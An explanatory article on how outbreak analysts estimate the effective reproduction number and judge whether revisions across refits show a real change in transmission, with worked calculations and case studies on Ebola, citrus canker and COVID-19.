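# Detecting changes in transmission during an outbreak by refitting forecasting models

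## What does an outbreak model estimate, and what counts as a change in dynamics?

Infectious-disease analysts fit mathematical models to counts of reported cases to estimate how strongly an infection is spreading and how many cases will follow. New counts keep arriving during an outbreak, as they did in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so analysts refit the model with each batch, which tends to change the estimates. This can happen because transmission itself has changed, for example when people start avoiding one another or a more contagious variant arrives. But the estimates can also change just because the analysts have another week of data or a laboratory has cleared its backlog.

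### Transmission and speed

The usual measure of transmission is the effective reproduction number, R_t, which is the average number of people each case infects under the conditions at time t. The outbreak grows when R_t is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. In *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020) distinguish this "instantaneous" number from a "case" version, which is the average number of people that someone infected at time t goes on to infect. The case version depends on what happens after time t, so it can start to fall before an intervention begins. Real-time work therefore mostly relies on the instantaneous number.

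An R_t of 2 means that cases roughly double with each generation of infections, but a generation might take three days or two weeks. How fast cases grow therefore also depends on the generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the infection of someone they infect. This interval varies from pair to pair, so analysts describe it with a probability distribution. They rarely know when anyone caught the infection, so they often substitute the serial interval, the time between the two people's first symptoms.

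We can use the generation interval to convert R_t into a growth rate, r, which is the proportional change in new cases per day. If every interval lasts exactly T days, then R = e^(rT), and the doubling time is ln 2 / r. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* gives both formulas. For example, if R = 1.5 and the interval is three days, r is 0.135 per day and cases double in about five days. With a fifteen-day interval, they double in about 26 days.

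The growth rate also depends on how much the intervals vary. For a simple epidemic model in which they vary widely, Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022), in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, give the formula r = (R − 1)/T. The same R of 1.5 and mean of three days then give a doubling time of just over four days. Both formulas put r = 0 at R = 1, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether an epidemic is classed as growing or declining. The size of R_t is more sensitive to assumptions about the intervals. When Parag and colleagues simulated an Ebola epidemic and analysed it with a mean interval a third too short, the R_t estimates shifted while the growth rate stayed mostly stable.

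Differences between R_t estimates can affect political debate. On 27 October 2020 the Bavarian governor, Markus Söder, cited an R_t of 0.57 for the state, and opposition politicians demanded looser restrictions. Germany's federal public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, estimated 0.9 for Bavaria on the same day. Brockhaus, Wolffram and colleagues (2023) report in *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?* that Söder's figure came from another research centre, whose model implied a mean generation interval of 10.3 days, compared with the Institute's 4 days. Under the fixed-interval formula, a rate of decline that gives an R_t of 0.9 with a 4-day interval gives about 0.76 with a 10.3-day interval. The interval alone could therefore explain roughly two-fifths of the gap, and other differences between the methods would have to explain the rest.

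### The renewal model

The renewal model turns R_t and the generation interval into an expected number of cases for a particular day. Write I_t for the new cases on day t, and w_s for the probability that a generation interval lasts s days. Total infectiousness, Λ_t, is the sum of past cases weighted by how infectious they are now:

Λ_t = w_1 × I_(t−1) + w_2 × I_(t−2) + w_3 × I_(t−3) + …

New cases then follow a Poisson distribution, the standard description of random counts, with mean R_t times total infectiousness:

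I_t ~ Poisson(R_t × Λ_t)

Suppose an infection has a mean generation interval of three days, with a quarter of transmissions happening two days after infection, half after three days and a quarter after four. (Influenza is not far off: the modellers behind *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* assumed a mean serial interval of 3.6 days.) Clinics recorded 28 new cases four days ago, 32 three days ago and 36 two days ago. Total infectiousness today is

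0.25 × 36 + 0.5 × 32 + 0.25 × 28 = 32.

Yesterday's cases don't add to the total, because nobody in this example infects anyone after only one day. If R_t is 1.5, the expected number of new cases today is 48, but chance alone would make the actual count vary between about 35 and about 62 on 95% of days.

The simplest estimate of R_t is the day's cases divided by the total infectiousness, so 40 cases give 40/32, or 1.25. Under the Poisson assumption, its standard error is the estimate divided by the square root of the number of cases, here 0.20, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.86 to 1.64. Because the interval includes 1, analysts cannot tell from one day's count whether this outbreak is growing. They usually assume R_t is constant over a window, often seven days, and divide the window's total cases by its summed total infectiousness. With 280 cases and the same ratio, the interval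 narrows to about 1.10 to 1.40.

Even that is probably too narrow. Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson model allows (overdispersion), for instance because a few people infect many others. In *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number*, Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) simulated outbreaks in which the variance was only one and a half times the mean. In one such scenario, nominal 90% intervals from the Poisson model contained the true value 82% of the time.

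A renewal model needs only case counts and a generation interval, but choosing the interval implicitly means choosing a model of the disease's course. *On the Equivalence of Instantaneous and Mechanistic Reproduction Numbers* (Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, 2026) shows this by comparing the renewal model with compartmental models, which divide a population into groups such as susceptible, infectious and recovered and track the flow between them. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the two approaches define the same R_t. The generation interval then follows from how long people stay infected before becoming infectious and how long they remain infectious afterwards.

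### Refitting, windows and hindsight

Each forecast has a forecast origin, the date after which it uses no data. Keeping strictly to this cutoff makes a test on past data resemble real forecasting. The analyst also chooses how far back the data go. With an expanding window, the model uses everything from the start of the record up to the origin. *Scalable model selection for count time series with structural breaks* (2026), a study of organ-transplant numbers, follows a typical procedure. To predict week t h weeks in advance, it fits the model to weeks 1 through t − h, then moves forward a week and fits again. With a rolling window, old data drop out as new data enter. *SpatialEpiBench* (2026), a comparison of epidemic forecasting methods, trains its models from scratch every eight time steps on the most recent 100 observations.

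The choice of fitting window affects how a change in transmission appears in the estimates. Suppose, for simplicity, that total infectiousness stays constant while R_t holds at 1.5 for thirty days and then drops overnight to 0.8. An analyst who fits one constant R to an expanding window gets 1.48 one day after the drop, 1.37 after a week, and 1 only after 75 days. A seven-day rolling window gives 1.2 after three days and 0.8 after seven. With the expanding window, a sudden drop appears as months of small downward revisions, which an analyst could easily mistake for a slow improvement.

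*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) reports the same behaviour in simulated financial series. After a break, the full window keeps including old data, and a fixed rolling window mixes old and new data for about one window length. But the variance of an estimate grows as the window shrinks. In a simulated economy in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a window of 40 observations gave an erratic path, one of 160 gave a smooth but delayed path, and one of 80 was the least bad. For COVID-19 hospital admissions in Virginia, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *EpiFlow*, settled on windows of 10 to 16 weeks after finding that longer histories made the series look less predictable. An analyst can also keep the whole record and let R_t vary within the model, but the estimates then depend on assumptions about how R_t varies instead of on the choice of window.

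When a model is refitted, later counts can also change its estimate of R_t for a past date, even if no earlier count has been revised. Later counts carry information about that date because people infected around then went on to infect others in the following days. A filtered estimate of R_t for 1 March uses only counts up to 1 March, while a smoothed estimate also uses later counts. Parag and Donnelly (2022), in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, use the difference between the two estimates to measure how much information the later counts add. In their simulations of Ebola and COVID-19, the difference was much larger after a rise in R_t than after a fall, mainly because rises tend to begin when there are few cases, which is also why rises take longer to detect.

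### Jumps, drifts and depletion

A regime shift is a lasting change in the process that generates infections. This excludes one-off events, such as a crowded funeral that infects twenty people, and changes only in the estimates or the reporting, such as a rise in recorded cases after a new testing centre opens.

A compartmental formula for R_t helps to pin this down:

R_t = β_t × D × S_t/N

Here β_t is the transmission rate (how many people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible), D is the average number of days a person stays infectious, and S_t/N is the share of the population still susceptible. A sudden change in transmission is a step in β_t. Gostic and colleagues built one kind of test data this way, setting the reproduction number to 2.0, then 0.8, then 1.15, to imitate a government imposing restrictions and later partly lifting them.

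Behaviour may also change gradually. *Characterizing the reproduction number of epidemics with early sub-exponential growth dynamics* (2016) models a transmission rate that declines exponentially towards a lower level. If R_t starts at 2 and the gap between it and 1 shrinks by 5% a day, R_t reaches about 1.5 after two weeks and 1.25 after four. This is a lasting change in the process, so it counts as a regime shift, but no single day separates the old regime from the new one. An analyst who fits a model with a change point, a date at which a parameter jumps to a new value, will still get an estimated date for the shift.

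Depletion of susceptible people lowers R_t without a regime shift. In a city of 300,000 with an initial reproduction number of 1.5 and a constant transmission rate, R_t is still 1.485 after 3,000 infections. After 100,000 infections it is 1, and the epidemic has peaked. Contacts and the pathogen have not changed, and a model that includes the susceptible population would have predicted the slowdown from the first day. The simple renewal model has no term for that population, so its R_t estimates fall. A fall in R_t, even one measured without error, is therefore not enough to establish a regime shift.

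Depletion hardly matters in many outbreaks. *Multi-population stochastic modeling of Ebola in Sierra Leone* makes the standard simplification that when an outbreak is tiny relative to the population, S_t is close to N, so R_t changes only with the transmission rate. However, this assumes that people mix evenly. A household or village could have few susceptible people left long before the national figures showed any depletion.

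Behaviour that responds to the epidemic is harder to classify. *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence* (Barboza, Pasquier and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier model by Mahmud and colleagues, in which people cut their contacts as infections become more common, with a delay and according to a response curve. This response can produce repeated waves even if neither the curve nor the pathogen changes. Someone who fitted a plain compartmental model to such an epidemic could conclude that the transmission rate had changed several times. It seems more useful to reserve "regime shift" for a change in the curve itself, but then whether a shift has occurred depends on which model the analyst assumes.

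### Why an estimate moves after a refit

There are four reasons, and they can act together:

1. More information. New counts reduce the uncertainty or supply hindsight about earlier dates, while transmission stays the same.
2. A real change. R_t has moved, through a regime shift or through depletion.
3. A wrong model. Its assumptions do not fit the outbreak, and the best-fitting values wander as data accumulate. The constant R that took 75 days to reach 1 is an example, in which a real change sets off the movement and the model distorts its size and timing.
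4. A reporting artefact. The counts have moved because of how cases are found, dated or recorded. In New York City in the second half of 2020, Barboza and colleagues found that weekend counts averaged 0.63 of the surrounding week's daily mean, against 1.14 from Monday to Friday. A typical Saturday figure was thus a little over half of Friday's.

Different causes can produce the same case counts. If 48 cases appear on the day with a total infectiousness of 32, an R_t of 1.5 would explain them. So would an R_t of 1 if 16 other people caught the infection elsewhere, or if clinics began finding 50% more cases that week. An R_t of 1.25 would fit nearly as well, because it predicts 40 cases on average and 48 is well within the Poisson range around 40.

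Waiting can help distinguish better detection from faster transmission. If detection improved once and then held steady, the past counts that make up total infectiousness also become 50% larger within a few days, and the estimate of R_t drops back to 1. If R_t really is 1.5, the estimate stays high. Infection from outside is harder to distinguish from local transmission. *Identifiability and Information-Based Inference for Epidemic Transmission Models Under Partial Observation* (2026) treats the infection pressure on a susceptible person as the sum of a local part, which depends on contact with infectious people, and a constant outside part. If the data depend only on the sum, a higher local rate can offset a lower outside one. The analyst can separate them only if contact with infectious people varies over time and the data are good enough to recover that variation.

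Barboza and colleagues fitted four models to 27 weeks of New York data containing 131,574 confirmed cases. Restarting the modelled epidemic at each of three waves cut the typical error by 48.6% compared with one continuous run. Adding responsive behaviour, with a separate response curve for each wave, cut it by a further 23.4%, although a score that also accounts for the uncertainty intervals barely changed. Even with this much data, the better fit did not identify the mechanism. A higher transmission rate matched the curve about as well as a lower one if people started reducing their contacts at a lower level of infection. The models also had no term for the share of infections that testing detected, so any change in testing would have shifted the estimates of those same parameters.

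## If the estimates move at every refit, has transmission changed?

The estimates can move even if transmission hasn't changed. A model that assumes R is constant still revises its estimate of R with almost every new batch of cases, because the new cases rarely match the old estimate exactly. If the model is correct, an analyst can calculate how large these revisions should be on average, but can't predict their direction. The analyst can therefore check whether the revisions are larger or more one-sided than they should be under a correct model. If they are, something is wrong with the constant model, but the cause could be its other assumptions or the data rather than a change in transmission.

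### How far should an estimate move?

In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of R, and updates it as data arrive. The estimate is the mean of the updated distribution. If the model and prior are right, today's estimate is the best prediction of next week's estimate. Suppose an analyst estimates R at 1.3 but expects next week's data to lower the estimate to 1.2. The analyst already has the reason for expecting that drop, so the estimate should be 1.2 now.

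Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use this property in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* to work out how much a rational person's beliefs should move. In one of their examples, a person watches two coin tosses and starts with a 25% belief that both will land heads. If the first coin lands tails, the belief drops to zero, and the squared change is 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the squared changes add up to 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty at the start, measured as 1/4 × 3/4.

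The same rule applies to an estimate of a quantity such as R, with variance as the measure of uncertainty:

expected (new estimate − old estimate)² = old variance − expected new variance

This check is useful for epidemics because it doesn't require knowing the true R, though it does require the variance of the estimates. Augenblick and Rabin applied their version to geopolitical forecasts by over three thousand people and found that beliefs moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. They also prove that without some such measure of uncertainty, any sequence of estimates could be rational, however much it moves. For example, a swing in estimated R between 0.9 and 1.6 is unremarkable after six cases, but it would be alarming after six thousand.

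The rule also implies that revisions should shrink. If every week supplies the same amount of information and one week's data alone would give a standard error of 0.2, the typical revision is about 0.14 when the second week arrives and 0.02 by the eleventh. An estimate that still moves by 0.1 at that point needs another explanation.

However, the rule holds on average over all the values of R the analyst considered possible, so the revisions in a single outbreak can look one-sided. Suppose the prior mean is 2.5 and the prior carries as much weight as five cases from a total infectiousness of 2. The true R is 1.3, and each week brings 13 cases from a total infectiousness of 10. The estimate goes from 2.5 to 1.50, 1.41, 1.38 and 1.36. Transmission is constant, but the estimate falls four times in a row because the data gradually outweigh the prior. Once the prior hardly matters, upward and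 downward revisions should be about equally likely, and the chance that six in a row go the same way is roughly 1 in 32.

### Testing a single revision

There is a matching result for estimates without a prior. The econometrician Hausman (1978), in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, compared an efficient estimate, meaning one with the smallest possible variance, with a less efficient estimate of the same quantity. If the model is correct, then

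variance of the difference = variance of the less efficient estimate − variance of the efficient one

Normally we would also need to know how strongly the two estimates are correlated, which is awkward for refits because the old and new estimates share data. Hausman avoids this by showing that the difference between the estimates must be uncorrelated with the efficient one. If they were correlated, we could use the difference to improve the efficient estimate, so it would not have been efficient.

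With an expanding window, the refit is the efficient estimate and the old fit is the less efficient one. The software company Estima notes in its documentation that the formula holds only if the less efficient estimate uses the same information as the efficient one, or less. Rolling windows break this condition because each refit discards some of the data used for the previous estimate.

Suppose that total infectiousness adds up to 100 in window A, which has 130 cases, and to 120 in window B, which has 120 cases. The estimate from A alone is 1.30. Adding B gives 250/220, or 1.14, so the revision is −0.16. Under the Poisson assumption, the variance of an estimate is R divided by total infectiousness. If R was constant, our best estimate of it is 1.136, and the calculation is:

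- Variance using A: 1.136/100 = 0.0114
- Variance using A and B: 1.136/220 = 0.0052
- Variance of the revision: 0.0114 − 0.0052 = 0.0062, so its standard error is 0.079
- z = −0.164/0.079 = −2.1

A revision at least this large, in either direction, would happen about 4% of the time if R were constant.

We could also compare the windows directly. B alone gives an estimate of 1.00, which is 0.30 below A's. The variance of that difference is 1.136/100 + 1.136/120 = 0.0208, so the standard error is 0.144 and the absolute value of z is again 2.1. The two tests always agree because the revision is always 120/220 of the difference between the windows. An analyst who reports both that the windows differ and that the estimate has been falling counts the same evidence twice.

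The Bayesian rule gives nearly the same answer. With a very weak prior, the expected squared revision after window A is 0.0071, so a typical revision is 0.084. The actual revision was 1.9 times as large. That ratio is slightly below 2.1 because this calculation uses the estimate available at the time, 1.30, instead of 1.14.

Transmission may have changed even if the new estimate lies inside the old 95% interval, as 1.14 does here (1.08 to 1.52). That interval describes how far the old estimate might be from the truth. The refit should usually be closer to the old estimate than that, because 130 of its 250 cases were also in the old fit. If R were constant, the refit would land inside the old interval about 99% of the time in this example. It would also be wrong to treat the two estimates as independent, which would reduce z to 1.3.

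The evidence for a change is fragile even when the analyst calculates it correctly. If the variance of the counts is three times what a Poisson model allows, every standard error grows by a factor of √3, z falls to 1.2, and a revision this large would happen by chance about 23% of the time. Variance only 13% above the Poisson level would bring z below the conventional threshold of 1.96. The analyst can't estimate the excess variance just from the scatter of counts around a constant R, because a real change would add to that scatter and become harder to detect. The variation within each window gives a better estimate. The calculation also assumes that the analyst chose the boundary between A and B before seeing the counts. A Bayes factor for the same counts can be much less decisive, depending on the prior.

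### How intervals narrow around a wrong value

Adding window B narrowed the 95% interval from 1.08–1.52 to 1.00–1.28. If R dropped from 1.3 to 1.0 between the windows, the narrower interval is centred on a value that R never had. The constant model estimates the average R over the two windows, weighted by total infectiousness. More data make that estimate more precise, but the variance formula does not measure whether the windows agree.

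The same thing happens in the earlier example in which R_t dropped from 1.5 to 0.8. If total infectiousness is 32 every day, the expanding-window estimate after 75 days is 1.00, with a 95% interval of 0.97 to 1.03. An analyst would confidently report that the outbreak was stable, even though each generation of cases was a fifth smaller than the last.

Intervals can also be too narrow when transmission is constant. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2014), in *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, simulated outbreaks with a fixed reproduction number and fitted a model with no random variation in transmission. When they fitted it to cumulative case counts, a common practice at the time, nominal 99% intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. An unusually high count in one week stays in every later total, but the fitting method treated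 each total as an independent observation. With intervals this narrow, ordinary revisions to the estimates would look like strong evidence that transmission had changed.

### Citrus canker in Miami

Citrus canker is a bacterial disease that spreads between trees mainly in wind-blown rain. In *Bayesian Analysis for Inference of an Emerging Epidemic*, Neri, Cook and colleagues (2014) studied an outbreak at four sites around Miami, where inspectors had mapped every citrus tree and assigned each infection over two years to a 30-day period. Their basic model had a constant dispersal distance, a constant rate of transmission between trees, and a constant rate of infection from outside the site. They fitted it to the first three months of data, then the first six, and so on up to 24.

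The estimates of dispersal distance were consistent with a constant value. At the smallest site, the estimate had settled by six months, when 69 of the 1,113 trees had canker, and later data barely changed it. The estimated transmission rate also became more precise, but it kept falling. The decline was clearer in estimates from six-month sliding windows.

Neri and colleagues then used the growing windows to forecast the epidemic up to month 18 at a site with 6,056 trees. With three months of data, the forecast was very uncertain but captured the general course. With six and then nine months, the forecasts narrowed but overshot by more and more, because the additional data narrowed the estimate around a transmission rate that was already out of date.

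An analyst working at the time could have noticed that the estimates were falling and the forecasts were repeatedly too high. That would have been good reason to distrust the constant rate, but not enough to replace it. When Neri and colleagues let the rate decline in a straight line, they needed at least 12 months of data to estimate the slope reliably, and by then the epidemic had slowed significantly. Supplying the slope from the full two-year record greatly improved the early forecasts, but nobody could have known that slope so early.

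Evidence from outside the refits also supports the case that transmission changed. The model accounted for which trees were still healthy, so a shrinking supply of healthy trees can't explain the decline. Monthly transmission rates rose and fell together at the two neighbouring sites in Broward County. Three peaks in the rates coincided with major rainstorms, and the later slowdown coincided with a long drought.

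Even so, Neri and colleagues could not find a model that explained the rates from weather data. They also note that trees vary in susceptibility, for example with age and variety. If the most vulnerable trees caught canker first, the rest would be harder to infect, and the estimated rate would fall somewhat even in steady weather.

A simulation study shows more directly that estimates can drift without any intervention. In *Local dynamical survival analysis and human sensor networks*, Richter, Alexander and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple compartmental model to short windows of data on 5,000 simulated people. When the same type of model had generated the epidemic, the estimates stayed steady from window to window. They then used data from Epicast, a detailed simulation of about 11 million people in Ohio who meet at home, work and school. That run had no vaccination or policy changes, yet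 the estimates drifted substantially because the simple model did not match how infection spread in Epicast.

Comparing parameter estimates between windows could still warn of poor forecasts. Richter and colleagues tested whether the parameters differed between two adjacent weeks, then forecast the next one and two weeks. Larger differences were associated with worse forecasts. But when the test found no significant difference, the forecasts could be good or bad, because the best-fitting parameters could start to change the following week.

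### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

In *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014) refitted a model every week to the World Health Organization's counts for Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. They ran 300 simulations for each country and, when new counts arrived, adjusted the simulations and their parameters towards the data. Every parameter could therefore move each week, including those that the model's equations treated as constant. They acknowledged that this movement could come from the continuing process of fitting or from real changes in the epidemic.

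The Ebola estimates for Sierra Leone show how hard such movement is to interpret. Between 17 August and 28 September, the estimated reproduction number fell by 46%, but the estimated transmission rate per infectious person rose by 62%. The reproduction number also depends on the estimated infectious period, which must have shrunk by about two-thirds, to 2.9 days. Shaman and colleagues relied on the transmission rate and concluded that the epidemic was still growing. Someone who followed only the reproduction number would have concluded that Ebola was coming under control.

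The forecasts are easier to interpret. Each week the researchers made a "no change" forecast, which assumed that control efforts would stay as effective as they were. The table gives the errors in the forecasts of cumulative cases one week ahead.

| Forecast origin | Guinea | Liberia | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August | −13.6% | +1.6% | +5.0% |
| 24 August | −17.7% | +4.6% | −5.9% |
| 31 August | +0.5% | +8.6% | +1.9% |
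| 7 September | +11.8% | +4.1% | −1.6% |
| 14 September | +4.8% | +4.7% | +1.1% |
| 21 September | −2.8% | +8.4% | −2.9% |

All six Liberian forecasts were too high. If over- and underestimates were equally likely, the probability of six errors on the same side would be 1 in 32, and the probability of this happening in at least one of three countries would be about 1 in 11. The errors also grew at longer horizons: the forecast from 17 August was 109% too high by 28 September. In all 21 Liberian comparisons that Shaman and colleagues list across all horizons, the forecast was too high. But these comparisons are far from independent, because a low count in mid-September affects every forecast that runs past it.

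The largest single miss was Guinea's forecast from 31 August, which was 281% too high four weeks later. But Guinea's errors went in both directions, which suggests an unstable forecast more than a lasting slowdown.

Shaman and colleagues considered five explanations for why their forecasts for Liberia were too high: a poor model, late reporting that made recent counts too low, a less transmissible virus, local immunity, and better control. They suspected that biased data was the main cause and that the model and better control contributed less. The refits could not distinguish between a growing backlog of unreported cases and a real slowdown, because both would make the forecasts too high. Analysts who repeatedly refitted a Gompertz growth curve during the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak faced a similar ambiguity.

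There were also reasons to doubt the model and its intervals. Shaman and colleagues fitted cumulative counts because this gave smoother parameter estimates over time. King and colleagues warned that fitting cumulative counts can create false precision, and although they tested a different fitting method, their warning seems relevant here too. They also fitted a constant-parameter model with random variation to weekly counts from the same epidemic. For Liberia and Guinea, the simulated outbreaks were more erratic from week to week than the real counts, which suggests that a simple constant-parameter model was inadequate in both countries, although only Liberia's forecasts erred consistently in one direction.

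### Models that let R_t vary

A model that lets R_t vary can follow real changes in transmission, but it will also follow some of the noise. Suppose each day's refit moves the estimate 30% of the way towards that day's ratio of cases to total infectiousness, and this ratio has a standard error of 0.2. Even if the true R_t never changes, the estimate will keep varying around it with a standard deviation of about 0.08, however long the outbreak lasts. A model with a constant R avoids this because each new day has less weight as the record grows.

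Simulations in *Time-varying reproduction number estimation* show the same behaviour. The true reproduction number was constant until an intervention, but when it was low and cases were few, the estimate drifted up and down before the intervention. The estimates were centred on the true value, so the method was not biased, but someone looking at a single simulated outbreak could have mistaken these movements for real changes.

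The rule about movement and variance needs adjusting here because today's R_t and yesterday's are different quantities in such a model. The model adds some uncertainty each day to allow for a possible change, and new data then reduce that uncertainty and move the estimate. The original rule applies to successive estimates for one fixed date, such as R_t on 1 March as estimated on 10 March, 20 March and 1 April. Transmission on 1 March cannot change later, so any revision must come from new information, revised data or a flaw in the method.

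Brockhaus and colleagues made this kind of comparison for COVID-19 in Germany, checking published R_t estimates against the same groups' estimates for the same dates, published 70 days later. The 95% intervals from the Swiss Data Science Center, which used the default intervals in the EpiEstim software, contained the later estimate only about 25% of the time. The centre smoothed the case counts before estimating R_t, and its intervals did not include the uncertainty this introduced. Much wider intervals from a group at the Jülich research centre contained the later estimate about 95% of the time.

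The Jülich group and two others, whose models assumed that R_t changes smoothly, tended to revise their estimates upwards when R_t was rising and downwards when it was falling. If the rise was already visible when a group published its estimate, the upward revision was predictable, which should not happen with a correct model. The revisions accompanied real changes in transmission, but their predictability shows that the estimates responded too slowly.

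### Which revisions are evidence of a change?

An estimate that moves at every refit is not in itself evidence that transmission has changed, and a narrowing interval is not evidence that transmission is stable. A revision suggests a change when it is larger than the accompanying fall in variance can explain, after allowing for overdispersion. A run of revisions in the same direction also suggests a change, provided that the prior no longer has much influence. With an expanding window, both signs usually reflect the same disagreement between earlier and later data, so the analyst should compare separate windows directly and treat the result as one piece of evidence.

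Even a clear disagreement between estimates counts only against the constant model. In Miami, the case for a real change was persuasive because the dispersal distance stayed stable, estimates for neighbouring sites moved together and the peaks matched storms. The Liberian refits had no comparable support, and the researchers thought biased data were the more likely explanation.

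## How do models let transmission vary, and how do their assumptions shape the result?

A model that put no limit on how fast R_t can change would treat every unusually high or low case count as a change in transmission. Practical estimators therefore make an assumption about how fast R_t can change, usually controlled by one setting. That setting largely determines whether a sudden drop in transmission looks sudden in the estimates.

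We can compare the main methods on the earlier example, in which total infectiousness stays at 32 a day and R_t drops overnight from 1.5 to 0.8, so expected daily cases fall from 48 to about 26. Unless stated otherwise, the figures assume that each day's count equals its expected value.

### Sliding windows

EpiEstim, the software for a method by Cori and colleagues, assumes that R_t has been constant over the last k days. The analyst starts with a gamma distribution as the prior, with shape a and rate c, which has mean a/c. Combining it with Poisson counts gives another gamma distribution:

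R_t ~ Gamma(a + cases in the window, c + total infectiousness summed over the window)

The mean is the first number divided by the second, so it is the ratio of cases to total infectiousness, shifted slightly towards the prior.

The prior hardly affects the estimate when a window contains 180 cases, but it matters when there are only three. *Unreported cases in the 2014-2016 Ebola epidemic* used a prior with mean 5 and standard deviation 5, which makes a = 1 and c = 0.2. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* used a prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 5, so a and c are both 0.04. If a window has three cases and a summed total infectiousness of 3, the first prior gives an estimate of 1.25 and the second gives 1.00. When cases stop, total infectiousness also shrinks towards zero and the estimate returns to the prior mean, so with the first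 prior the estimated R_t would eventually climb towards 5 as the outbreak died out.

The window length, k, controls how fast R_t may move. With a 14-day window, the estimate in our example falls by 0.05 a day after R_t drops to 0.8, and only reaches 1 on the tenth day. After a week it is still 1.15, with a 95% interval of about 1.05 to 1.25, so an analyst would confidently report growth.

As with a constant R, ten times as many cases would only narrow the interval around the wrong value, to 1.12–1.18. Steyn and Parag (2025), in *Robust uncertainty quantification in popular estimators of the instantaneous reproduction number*, found this in simulations and traced it to a contradiction in the method. The method assumes that R_t is constant from Monday to Sunday and also constant, at a different value, from Tuesday to the next Monday, but the two windows share six days.

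A shorter window reacts faster, but its estimates fluctuate more by chance. A three-day window completes the drop in three days, but its standard error is 0.09, compared with 0.06 for seven days and 0.04 for fourteen. Neighbouring three-day windows also share two days, so one chance cluster of cases raises three estimates in a row and can look like a brief resurgence. Weekly reporting patterns cause further fluctuations. When Brockhaus and colleagues varied the window on German COVID-19 data, lengths that were not multiples of seven days produced estimates that rose and fell every week.

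### Random walks

In a random-walk model, R_t changes by a random amount each day. In EpiFilter, which Parag (2021) introduced in *Improved estimation of time-varying reproduction numbers at low case incidence*, these daily changes have a standard deviation of η√R_(t−1). With the default η of 0.1, an R_t of 1 typically moves by 0.1 in a day and by just under 0.4 in two weeks.

EpiFilter stores a probability for each value of R_t on a fine grid and updates these probabilities daily:

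1. Prediction: spread yesterday's probabilities out according to the random walk, because R_t may have moved overnight.
2. Correction: multiply each probability by the Poisson probability of today's count at that value of R_t, then rescale so that the total is 1.

The result is a filtered estimate. In our example, each correction moves the estimate about 43% of the way towards that day's ratio of cases to total infectiousness. The table compares this filtering method with sliding windows. Its last column gives the standard deviation each method reports for its estimate after settling at 0.8.

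| Method and setting | After 1 day | After 3 days | After 7 days | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-day window | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 7-day window | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 14-day window | 1.45 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 0.04 |
| EpiFilter, η = 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| EpiFilter, η = 0.03 | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.01 | 0.06 |

With η = 0.1, the estimate is below 1 by the third day, but its 95% interval settles at roughly 0.61 to 1.02, which doesn't rule out growth. The seven-day window's estimate takes longer to fall below 1, but its interval narrows to 0.69 to 0.92. EpiFilter's interval stays wider because the model assumes that R_t can change every day.

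EpiFilter also adapts to the amount of data. With a tenth as many cases, each correction moves the estimate only 16% of the way, and the estimate takes about a week to reach 1. An estimate from a seven-day window would cross 1 after five days regardless of the number of cases, but it would be much noisier.

A second pass backwards through the data gives smoothed estimates, which spread a sudden drop over the days before and after it. In our example, the smoothed estimate has already fallen to about 1.2 on the last day before the drop. Someone comparing the smoothed estimates with the date of a lockdown might conclude that transmission had started falling before the lockdown.

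Parag tested EpiFilter on simulated Ebola epidemics, including 200 in which R_t dropped from 2 to 0.5. Its average squared error was at most half that of the next best method, and often a tenth. However, EpiFilter's estimates were smoothed, so the estimate for each date also used later cases, while the window methods used only past cases. Some of its advantage therefore came from later cases, which an analyst doesn't have when estimating R_t for the latest date.

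### Estimating the setting from the data

Analysts often leave k or η at its default. Steyn and Parag instead calculate how well each value would have predicted the next day's count throughout the outbreak. They convert this into a probability for each value and use the probabilities to weight an average of the R_t estimates. The final interval therefore includes uncertainty about k or η, which is left out when analysts choose the single window with the smallest forecast error.

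In the simulations, averaging greatly improved the coverage of EpiEstim's 95% intervals. When R_t rose and fell in a smooth wave, the default intervals contained the true value 8.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% after averaging. When R_t moved in steps, coverage rose from 74.4% to 94.4%. Averaging made less difference to EpiFilter, whose coverage in the smooth-wave simulation rose from 81.1% to 92.2%.

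Steyn and Parag then applied the methods to the 2021 Delta outbreak in Auckland, New Zealand. On 13 September the government announced that R_t was consistently below 1 and that it would relax restrictions the following week. Both averaged models estimated R_t to be above 1 that day. With their default settings, EpiFilter did so on 20 September and EpiEstim on 30 September.

The 17-day lead applies only to the central estimate, and a central estimate above 1 is weak evidence of growth. The averaged models' 95% intervals did not exclude 1 until 30 September, only a day before those of the default versions. The faster models would have justified concern earlier, but they would hardly have supported a firm conclusion any sooner.

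Settings chosen from the data also need some caution. For Auckland, a two-day window in EpiEstim received almost all the probability. Steyn and Parag had first smoothed the counts with a five-day moving average, so neighbouring values shared most of their data. That makes yesterday's value a better guide to today's and probably favours short windows. Overdispersion could have a similar effect, because a Poisson model can fit the extra noise only by varying R_t.

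### Gaussian processes

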